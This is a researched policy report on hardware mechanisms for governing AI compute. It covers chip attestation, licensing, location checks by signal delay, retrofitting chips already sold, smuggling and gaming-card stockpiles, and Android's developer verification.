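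To check the chip, a remote verifier sends a *challenge*, a random number that it has never used before. The chip uses its secret key to sign the challenge together with the value of *R*. The verifier checks that the signature is valid and that the challenge is the one it sent, then compares *R* with a list of approved values. Without a fresh challenge, the owner could record one valid report and keep resending it.

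The H100 has both attestation and *secure boot*, a start-up check that refuses software without an approved digital signature. Attestation by itself doesn't prevent anyone from running unapproved software.

A valid report is good evidence that a genuine chip started up with approved software, but that software may still have flaws that an attacker can exploit later. The report also doesn't show what the software is being used for. If the approved list includes ordinary training tools, the report looks the same whether someone is training a weather model or a forbidden chatbot, so the approved software would have to record or limit the work. If an owner keeps a chip offline, it sends no report, so the verifier needs a register of the chips that should be reporting. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and Ansari considers current protected modes better suited to checking one chip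 than a whole run.

### Checking a training run afterward

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system of records for data-center chips. Each chip's *firmware*, the basic software that operates it, would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Attestation would show that the owner had not replaced this firmware. Developers would also keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights.

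Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the developer would have to match each snapshot of model weights to a training transcript. The two sides would then repeat parts of the training to confirm that the transcript leads to those weights. They could do this on a computer cluster that both trusted, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over its data or models.

A small sample can be enough. If a hidden run used a fraction *f* of the owner's chips and each of them logged a snapshot, a random sample of *n* chips would miss the run with probability of about:

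(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a training run, inspectors who checked 44 chips at random would have less than a 1% chance of missing it.

Nobody has yet developed an efficient and provably secure way to check the transcripts. Inspectors can also sample only the chips they know about. Shavit accepts that untracked chips set a minimum size for the training runs the system can detect, much as uncontrollable computers set a minimum for the export limits of the 1990s.

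The design does not cover personal computers. Shavit acknowledges that consumer GPUs could run an illegally trained model, but considers policing people's own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The system therefore avoids the escalation argument's conclusion by not trying to control small-scale training or inference.

### Licenses, meters and limits on links

With licensing added to attestation, an authority can control whether a chip runs. The chip stores the authority's public key and generates a random number. The authority signs that number along with the license's terms, and the chip runs until the license expires. The number changes with each license, so the owner can't reuse an old license.

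In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described a version called *offline licensing*, which slows a GPU without a valid license to 1% of its normal speed. Intel has sold server chips that use related technology to let customers unlock features by paying for a license.

A license can also limit how many operations the chip may perform. An H100 that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful work would use up an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP in about 12 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 100,000 such licenses, so the authority would have many chances to ask questions about it. Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the chip only has to count operations, not work out what the program does. However, the allowance limits weather models as much as AI.

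The circuitry could be small. James Petrie, a hardware security researcher, has designed an off-switch made of thousands of separate blocks, each controlling an essential part of the chip. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add defenses against physical attacks.

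Other designs limit the links between chips. In the *fixed set*, another of the RAND mechanisms, chips exchange data quickly within an approved group and slowly with any chip outside it. The US Commerce Department has asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte per second for outside links. That limit would not have stopped the training of INTELLECT-1 across three continents, because the sites combined their results only once every 38 minutes. At 16 bits each, the model's 10 billion weights total 20 gigabytes, which would take 20 seconds to send at the permitted speed. A model with a trillion weights would take more than half an hour to send over one link, but its developers could divide the transfer among many links.

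The most flexible proposal, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG), puts a separate *guarantee processor* between the AI chip and the outside world, with both inside a sealed enclosure. It comes from a three-part series of reports in 2025. The guarantee processor could record how much compute a training run used, confirm which data went into it, or stop it. Updates could change the processor's rules. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its keys and might permanently disable the chip. Engineers have not worked out how much routing all the AI chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down.

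*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes combining several of these devices in a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a threshold. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) calls for hardware to help enforce limits on running models as well as on training them. This would extend the controls to small machines, since Aguirre estimated that running GPT-4 at the speed at which people process text took 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the theoretical capacity of one to ten H100s.

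Attestation might reduce the pressure to ban open models. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governments could let people share weights widely if the chips that run them enforced safeguards, for example by capping workloads that lack attestation. But small models already run on consumer hardware, so applying this approach to them would require the same controls on ordinary computers that critics of a ban fear.

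### Finding a chip by signal delay

A chip that can sign a challenge can also help to show where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends the challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is within a distance *d* of the server:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Light travels at about 300,000 kilometers per second in a vacuum, so if a signal makes the round trip between a server and a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Light travels through optical fiber at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 1,000 kilometers if the whole route is fiber. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further.

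Suppose a company exports chips to Singapore and officials suspect they are now in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. Even at the speed of light, a round trip between the two cities takes more than 17 milliseconds. A signed reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen, as long as the signing key was still inside the chip. The test is less useful near a border, where a few dozen kilometers change the delay by less than a millisecond.

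An owner can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay. Slow networks also add delay, so this doesn't prove that the chip has moved, but it leaves the owner unable to prove that it hasn't. Making a chip seem closer is harder, but if the verifier allows for the usual detours and congestion on the internet, a smuggled chip with an unusually direct connection could pass for a nearby chip with a slower one. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also warn that an adversary could take over the timing servers. They recommend a register of chips and a dense network of servers near the most likely smuggling routes.

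The estimated cost is under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s. The method works only after the chips are installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect theft from a warehouse until a chip fails to report.

Attestation can expose a fake chip that could pass a visual inspection, because the fake lacks the secret key needed to answer the challenge. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment describes non-working copies of servers, with labels and serial numbers, that were meant to deceive inspectors after the real servers had left.

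Satellite navigation could also locate chips, but it would require an antenna. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take two to four years to develop.

### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. The highest rating, "currently deployable", went mostly to measures that don't change the chip, such as inspections, export controls and cloud companies' records. The mechanisms in this table all scored lower.

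| Mechanism | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Attestation based on existing commercial features | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Plausible, but lacks a working prototype |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D | Plausible, but lacks a working prototype |
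| Verified claims using FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Plausible, but lacks a working prototype |
| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative | No clear way to build it yet |
| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | No clear way to build it yet |

Aarne, Fist and Withers were more optimistic in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, because AI chips already had much of the necessary technology. But they expected a full version to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, which is at least five and a half years in total. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it will fall about 400-fold in that time. A control designed for today's large clusters might then cover only a small part of the hardware that could train a dangerous model.

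*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests a defense contract with Nvidia to speed up development of the new chip features. The US government could legally compel Nvidia to put the contract ahead of other orders. Even if this worked, chips without the features would stay in use, and retrofitting them is difficult.

### Location checks in late 2026

In the United States, the political dispute has mainly been about how to verify where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make exporters verify that advanced AI chips had not gone to forbidden destinations. An amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) required every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department more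 choice. The department could accept periodic site inspections as well as location signals.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so smugglers could prepare for them. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include the bill in the annual defense act. Rehman expected the final text of that act in December.

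The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview from MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives never put this in writing.

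Nvidia has built its own version, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the Commerce Department uses the records in audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions in use. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

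In August 2025, Nvidia published a statement opposing remote shutdown, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would be a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends this objection to mandatory location checks. The bill's supporters respond on a campaign page, *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or *geofencing*, which restricts a device to certain places.

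That clause limits what officials can demand under the act, but a chip that can prove its identity and location to a remote server already has much of what licensing requires. A later law could require firmware that slows the chip when the proof fails. Location checks are a modest measure in themselves, but people who worry that they will lead to licensing have some reason to.

The Chinese government has shown the same suspicion. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, its export-compliant chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. Putting controls into exported chips gives rival governments another reason to develop their own chips.

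### What happens when someone attacks the chip

Attackers have repeatedly broken commercial hardware meant to keep secrets from its owner. Researchers found a series of serious flaws in Intel's SGX, which was supposed to protect programs even from the computer's operator. In 2025, academic teams with physical access to servers defeated newer protections from Intel and AMD using inexpensive equipment. Manufacturers designed these features mainly for cloud computing, where the customer's data is kept in a guarded building, and generally don't promise that the features will resist sophisticated physical attacks.

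Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can seriously undermine attestation by signing false reports about any software. Imperfect protection may still be enough against individuals and most companies if breaking the chip costs more than obeying the rule. Each chip has a different key, so a verifier that discovers a stolen one can cancel it without affecting other chips. A flaw in the firmware would do more damage, since one person could publish a method that thousands of owners could use.

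States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits. Ansari doubts that even a state could afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and considers tampering during design or manufacture the more serious threat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices. If a factory secretly produced 1,000 altered devices and inspectors tested one in every thousand of all its devices, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered device.

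An attacker would have to break many chips to train a forbidden model, but Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking a single device might be enough to steal a powerful model's weights. Protected hardware is therefore more promising as a limit on training than as a guarantee that no model will leak.

For agreements between states, Aarne, Fist and Withers propose relying on *tamper-evidence*, meaning that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests supplementing license firmware on current chips with security cameras, because the firmware alone is very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. Both methods require inspectors to have access, so a country that openly left the agreement could expel them and tamper with its chips undisturbed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that on-chip methods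 would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing but face severe, unsolved hardware security problems.

### Who holds the keys

The central political question about licensed chips is who controls the key used to sign the licenses. If the hardware became secure, whoever held that key could shut down a rival's data centers by declining to renew their licenses. The rival would have little recourse, and better-engineered chips would leave it with even less.

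Critics raised concerns about remote attestation long before AI chips existed. In 1999, Intel, Microsoft, IBM and other companies formed an alliance to build attestation into personal computers, which they called *trusted computing*. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in an FAQ first published in 2002 that it would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He warned that a software company could use it to make documents unreadable in competitors' programs. He also imagined a future American president with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to switch off every PC there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more.

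Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002). He warned that a company or government that disliked a document could send out new rules that made every computer refuse to open it. Like Anderson, he objected to machines that enforce someone else's rules against their owners.

Attestation can also protect the weaker party. A hospital that rents a cloud computer can use attestation to check that the large company providing it isn't running software that reads patients' records. Under a ban on independent AI, the state would instead use it to check that chip owners were complying. Phones already use attestation in a similar way, letting an app's maker check the user's device.

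*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a licensing system could let a verifier see how chips are used without giving it the power to block that use. This would limit the danger, and it would suit countries that want evidence about one another but won't risk letting a foreign party shut down their chips.

A *multisignature* scheme divides control of licensing among several key-holders. A chip accepts a license only if at least *k* of the *n* key-holders have signed it. Any group of *k* can approve a license, and any group of *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. If three governments hold keys and all three must sign, no pair can secretly authorize a project, but any one government can stop everyone's chips. If two signatures are enough, no single government can stop the chips, but two can combine against the third. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an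 NPT for AI* (2025) compares multiparty control of large training runs to distributing a veto.

Each government would also have to trust that the others had not hidden a weakness in the chip. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. In one of their designs, rival blocs each build a guarantee processor, and the device locks if the two processors disagree. They suggest this might raise the cost of the added security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. They reject a simpler plan in which each bloc builds the other's processor, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

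Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025) that industrial-scale AI hardware should keep running only if it received signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would not name particular devices, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips while renewing another's. Buterin wanted the system to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, without affecting consumer laptops.

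The proposal answers Anderson's objection only if everyone depends on the same signatures. A country with a large stock of unlicensed chips could persuade a friendly signatory to refuse to sign, then keep computing while its rivals stopped. The mechanism would also be too indiscriminate for most versions of a ban, because it could not allow medical research while blocking a forbidden training run, or permit one supervised project while everyone else waited. A monopolist would have no use for it because its own chips would stop too.

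## Chips already sold and the difficulty of retrofitting controls

Manufacturers could build attestation and licensing into new chips, but the chips they have already sold would keep working without them. To control those chips, a government would have to modify them, collect them or wait for them to fail.

### How much hardware already exists

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that 20.2 million H100-equivalents were sold through 2025, counting dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It converts each type of chip to H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's. The estimates for individual chips could typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total includes chips that owners have since retired, but sales have grown so fast that this makes little difference.

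Many of those chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A government that froze all AI hardware at that point would have found between a fifth and two-fifths of the capacity in warehouses, trucks and unfinished data centers.

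The stock has grown a great deal since then. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and each year's new chips would add 1.6 times the capacity of all the chips sold before them. Delaying on-chip controls by a year would therefore more than double the capacity that lacks them.

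The number of chips is a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 800,000 of its own TPU v5e AI chips in 2023, with a combined capacity equal to about 158,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about as many newer TPUs, with a combined capacity equal to 2 million H100s (Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, 2026).

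The gap between the number of devices and their computing capacity is even greater for personal computers, which these totals exclude. Manufacturers shipped 68.8 million graphics processors for PCs in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dominates AIB GPU Market With 92% Share In Q1 2025*. That figure includes *integrated graphics*, which are built into a computer's main processor. At that rate, about 275 million would ship in a year. If each ran at 10¹² FLOP/s, as an ordinary laptop does, together they would equal about 275,000 H100s, or 1.4% of the AI chip capacity sold through 2025. If one in ten were a gaming card a hundred times as fast, the total would equal about 3 million H100s, nearly all of it from the gaming cards.

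A ban on training could therefore cover most of the world's computing capacity without applying to personal computers. Aarne and Petrie also think that training a model that is very powerful for its time across many home computers will probably never be feasible.

A ban on running models would be harder to confine to data centers, because some laptops have enough shared memory to hold larger models than a gaming card can. Wccftech's total includes both these laptops and cheap ones with little memory, without separating them.

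### A stockpile of gaming cards

Someone who can't buy data-center chips might collect gaming cards instead. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, simulates how many high-end cards Chinese buyers could acquire by 2035. It considers three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** buyers import cards legally but avoid provoking stricter export controls. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and the policy on gaming cards stays about the same.
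- **Massive investment:** buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible because the US would probably respond, so it treats the result as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** buyers can import fewer cards legally and have to smuggle others.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. IAPS estimates that better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by a factor of about 3.

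The best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that a data-center GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. Data-center GPUs' higher processing speed and memory bandwidth account for most of this difference.

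Suppose a buyer had a million cards in 2025, each a third as fast as an H100, for a total equal to about 333,000 H100s. Cutting the stockpile by half an order of magnitude would leave 316,000 cards, equal to about 105,000 H100s. At half their peak speed, these could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's upper limit for a training run, in about five hours. The cut would help a government that only wanted to keep its lead, but would do little to help one prevent even a single forbidden training run.

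IAPS expected such a stockpile of gaming cards to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. That would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the frontier. China would have little reason to build the stockpile if its companies could make enough AI chips, which IAPS expected to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. Still, Chinese workshops were already adding memory to gaming cards or altering their shape to suit data centers.

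US export rules require a license to send the fastest gaming cards to China, but these cards qualify for a license exception because their makers didn't design or market them for data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, decides whether a sale can use the exception.

IAPS recommended keeping the distinction for now, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It advised BIS to deny the exception to buyers on US restricted lists and to exclude any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI jobs. It also wanted exporters to do more to check who their customers were.

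### Smuggled data-center chips

Buyers can also obtain data-center chips illegally. Aarne and Petrie think that the October 2023 export rule covered the right chips and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal ways around the controls.

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a wide range even compared with the country's total stock. The newsletter *Weekly* reproduces an estimate that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024. If the number smuggled was close to a million, either smuggled chips made up most of that stock or the estimate missed many of them.

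The smuggling trade is also large compared with the budget of BIS, the agency that polices it. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so the smuggled chips would have cost between $2.5 billion and $25 billion at ordinary prices. IAPS reported that BIS, which also oversees many other exports, had a budget of $191 million and had requested $223 million for fiscal year 2025. IAPS described the agency as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools.

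Smuggling makes it harder to add controls to chips after they are sold. The owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to register it or return it for modification, and can keep it offline so that the manufacturer doesn't learn where it is.

### Updating chips after sale

Engineers can't add circuits to a finished chip. To retrofit controls, they would have to change its firmware or put new equipment around it, such as a separate monitoring processor in a sealed case.

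Firmware updates would be the cheapest option because the manufacturer could send them over the internet. Scher and colleagues note that modern AI chips have security features that could support location tracking after an update, but no chip has the tracking firmware yet. Owners can also decline updates, so Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the firmware with important security patches, which would leave anyone who refuses tracking with known security flaws. Those flaws would be a serious problem for a cloud company with customers, but a much smaller one for a hidden cluster that never goes online. Scher and colleagues rate firmware tracking as somewhat useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips within a country, mainly those belonging to individuals and groups without a state's resources.

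Another option is *driver restrictions*. Nvidia's license already forbids using its consumer drivers in data centers. IAPS recommends that GPU makers also void the warranty and withdraw support when they suspect someone is using gaming cards in data centers. Such penalties can deter established companies. Aarne and Petrie observe that major companies don't take advantage of cheap gaming cards, for legal and practical reasons.

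A license doesn't stop a card from working. Nvidia could release a driver that slows AI programs, but owners could keep using the old one. Nvidia's earlier limiter on cryptocurrency mining applied only to new cards. IAPS thinks a determined buyer could probably manage without support, given enough engineering work.

Scher and colleagues estimate that engineers would need another two to five years to develop a more secure retrofit, with monitoring that could withstand secret attacks by a state. They think retrofitting chips could then take one to two years if governments were already tracking them, less than the four years that *Secure, Governable Chips* allowed for such features to spread. Both figures are judgments about something nobody has done on this scale.

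Governments also wouldn't be tracking every chip from the start. The draft treaty's timetable allows two years to find the smallest covered clusters, so retrofitting the last of them might take until the third or fourth year, even if the technology were ready on the first day.

Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of data-center chips, based mainly on manufacturers' records, then recall some of the chips for retrofitting. They expect high coverage because relatively few large companies own most data-center chips. But a state could pressure companies to falsify their records, so the census couldn't prove that no secret government data center existed.

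### Buying chips or moving them

A government could offer to buy chips instead of modifying them. By Epoch AI's figures, about 5.9 million H100-equivalents were outside the hands of the five largest owners at the end of 2025. Buying all of that capacity at the H100's price of $25,000 would cost:

5.9 million × $25,000 ≈ $147 billion

The actual cost might be much lower, because many newer chips provide the same capacity for less money and used chips lose value. But owners who wanted their chips for forbidden work would be the least willing to sell.

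Scher and colleagues also propose that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, to stop anyone from repairing them for use in a hidden cluster. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed.

The draft treaty's designers propose compulsory relocation for clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents. Owners would keep remote access to their chips, and inspectors and cameras could watch the chips without waiting for new features to be built into them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

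Moving the chips could take longer than finding them, because some facilities would first have to expand. The move would also inconvenience hospitals and laboratories that keep their computers on site to protect sensitive data, though Scher and colleagues don't consider the burden especially heavy.

Neither approach would be easy to apply to gaming cards. Millions of people own them, and a card in a distant data center is of little use to someone who wants it in a home computer. Aarne and Petrie concluded in 2025 that recalling existing uncontrolled consumer GPUs would probably be impractical. They added that restricting only new cards would hardly hinder malicious users, who could use old ones. They therefore favor exempting consumer GPUs, with checks on distributors to prevent anyone from building a large stockpile.

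Aarne and Petrie also doubt that there are enough gaming cards for a stockpile that would matter. This is hard to reconcile with IAPS's estimate that Chinese buyers could acquire millions, unless a stockpile matters only if it can keep up with the frontier. The exemption also depends on protecting the weights of dangerous models. Aarne and Petrie accept that people could fine-tune and run models on gaming cards, but expect the most powerful models to stay out of reach. This argument would fail if a developer released the weights of a dangerous model.

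### Waiting for old chips to fail

The last option is to control new chips and wait for the old ones to wear out. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about the exact figure. In an older analysis, it found that a chip generation tends to make up less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after its introduction.

That share falls largely because Nvidia keeps selling faster chips. Older chips may still work, and Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

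Better methods also make the surviving chips more useful. Suppose the original stock of uncontrolled chips is *S*, the chips have a mean life of τ years, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the surviving chips can do as much as this many chips could with today's methods:

*E* = *S* × *e*^(−*t*/τ) × *g*^*t*

With a mean life of five years, 37% of the chips remain after five years. If methods improve threefold a year, each remaining chip can do 243 times as much:

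0.37 × 243 ≈ 89

The smaller stock could therefore finish jobs that would take 89 times the original stock's computing power with today's methods, though the resulting models wouldn't necessarily be 89 times as intelligent. A cluster of 16 H100s would have about six left, but those six could do in eight days a job that once took all 16 two years.

Waiting reduces what the old chips can do only if they fail faster than methods improve. The break-even rate is:

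*g* = *e*^(1/τ) = *e*^(0.2) ≈ 1.22

This is an improvement of about 22% a year, below all the estimates of algorithmic progress in the table below.

| Estimate of progress | Yearly improvement factor | What the old stock can do after five years, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 1.22 | 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, on small runs | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 15 |
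| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 89 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 36,800 |

The calculation assumes that every chip, whatever its age, has the same chance of failing each year. It also assumes that no new uncontrolled chips reach the market and that the owners of old chips can get the latest methods. A mean life of three years would raise the break-even rate to 40% a year, while ten years would lower it to 11%. Data centers often replace working chips because newer ones use less electricity for the same job, but a ban that made new chips hard to get would give owners a reason to keep old ones longer.

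The formula also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of only about 31% a year. Chip failures would nearly cancel out that gain, leaving the old stock able to do only about 1.4 times as much after five years. For someone with enough chips to train at the scale of the 2023 frontier, it would be 15 times as much. Old laptops may therefore matter much less than old data-center clusters, at least for training. But a working chip can run any model that fits in its memory, including one that someone else trained long after the chip was sold.

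Aarne and Petrie argue that falling compute requirements needn't defeat controls, because people with more compute also benefit from better methods and can use their stronger models for defense. This could reassure a monopolist or a coalition with its own supervised project. Under a worldwide halt, nobody would be training stronger models for defense, so the treaty's research restrictions would have to keep improvement in methods below about 22% a year for waiting to work.

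## Phones, consoles and PCs that run only approved software

Engineers are still working out how to build controls into AI chips, but phone and console makers have controlled what runs on their products for decades. They sell *locked-down devices*, which run only software that someone other than the owner has approved. If a ban on independent AI ever had to cover ordinary machines, a government would probably start with the locks these companies already use.

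### Who holds the signing key

Phones use secure boot, as AI chips do. Each piece of start-up software checks the signature on the next, up to the operating system, and the phone won't finish starting up if a signature is wrong. Only the holder of the private signing key, usually the phone's maker, can create a valid signature.

*Code signing* extends the check to apps. The operating system looks for a valid signature before it runs an app, and the company that controls the signatures can withhold them. Apple also uses staff and automated tools to check apps for malware and breaches of its rules before they enter its store.

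Banks and game companies add their own checks to those built into the device. A bank's Android app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether the phone has a genuine, unmodified system. Google returns a signed result, and the bank decides whether to give the customer access. Someone who has replaced the phone's operating system can still use the phone, but may not be able to use the bank's app. Some PC games, such as *Battlefield 6*, require players to turn on secure boot.

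| Device | Who holds the main signing key | Can the owner override the start-up check? | Can the owner run unapproved programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple | No | Only their own test programs, with a certificate from Apple |
| Android phone | The phone's maker | On some models | Yes, but Google is making it harder |
| Games console | The console's maker | No | Generally not |
| Windows PC | Microsoft and the PC's maker | Usually | Yes, sometimes after a warning |

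A European law has made Apple allow other app stores in the EU, though Apple still checks and signs the apps. On a PC, secure boot protects only the start-up process, after which Windows will run almost anything the owner downloads or writes.

### Google's identity check for Android developers

Android phones have long allowed *sideloading*, installing software from outside the device maker's store. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps before people could install them on *certified* devices, the ones that come with Google's apps and services. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared this to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search. Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app.

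Google presented the plan as a way to reduce fraud. Scammers were using fake apps to steal financial data, and could return under a new name whenever Google removed one. Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan. Frey reported over 50 times more malware from internet sources than from Google's store. This suggests that sideloading is risky, but it doesn't show how much of the risk an identity check would remove, since a criminal may be able to register with someone else's documents.

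F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, warned that the rule would end the project. Android Authority explained that developers would have to give Google their apps' identifiers and signing keys, and F-Droid said it could neither force volunteer developers to register nor claim the identifiers on their behalf. The digital rights group EFF objected that "when you set up a gate, you invite authorities to use it". It pointed to ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, which Apple had removed at least partly because of threats from the US government. Google had quickly removed similar apps from its own store afterward.

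Fifty-six organizations from 19 countries signed an open letter against Google's plan to make Android developers register, according to It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*. CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* reports that they asked Google to drop the requirement for apps outside its own store. The campaign also urged developers not to register, in the hope that the program would fail without them.

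Google kept its developer verification requirement for Android but added a way around it. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) described an "advanced flow" for experienced users. The owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and then confirms the change. The restart cuts off a scammer who is on the line or watching the screen remotely, and the wait gives the victim time to think. After that, the owner can install unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

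Keep Android Open, the campaign behind the letter, calls this a deterrent that Google could tighten or remove at any time. Google does control the process, but the owner goes through it only once. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that people who install apps from a computer with ADB, Android's developer tool, don't have to wait.

Google's Android app verification rule took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for seven participating stores. Apps from other stores were exempt at that stage, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. On November 19 Google announced that the worldwide rollout would begin in January 2027 with the same seven stores, then expand over several months to every source of apps. Full verification requires government identification and a $25 fee, according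 to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). Students and hobbyists don't need to provide identification or pay the fee if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices.

F-Droid was still operating in late September and preparing its biggest update in a decade (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). Its ability to keep operating will be fully tested only when Google's sideloading rule covers every source.

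Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. That figure counts installs rather than apps, so a few very popular apps could make up most of it while many small ones remain unregistered. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, points out that the remaining share, though under 1%, matters to the developers whose apps are in it. The 99% figure would also be a poor guide to how well a ban on AI software worked, because the people a ban is meant to stop would be looking for the unregistered apps.

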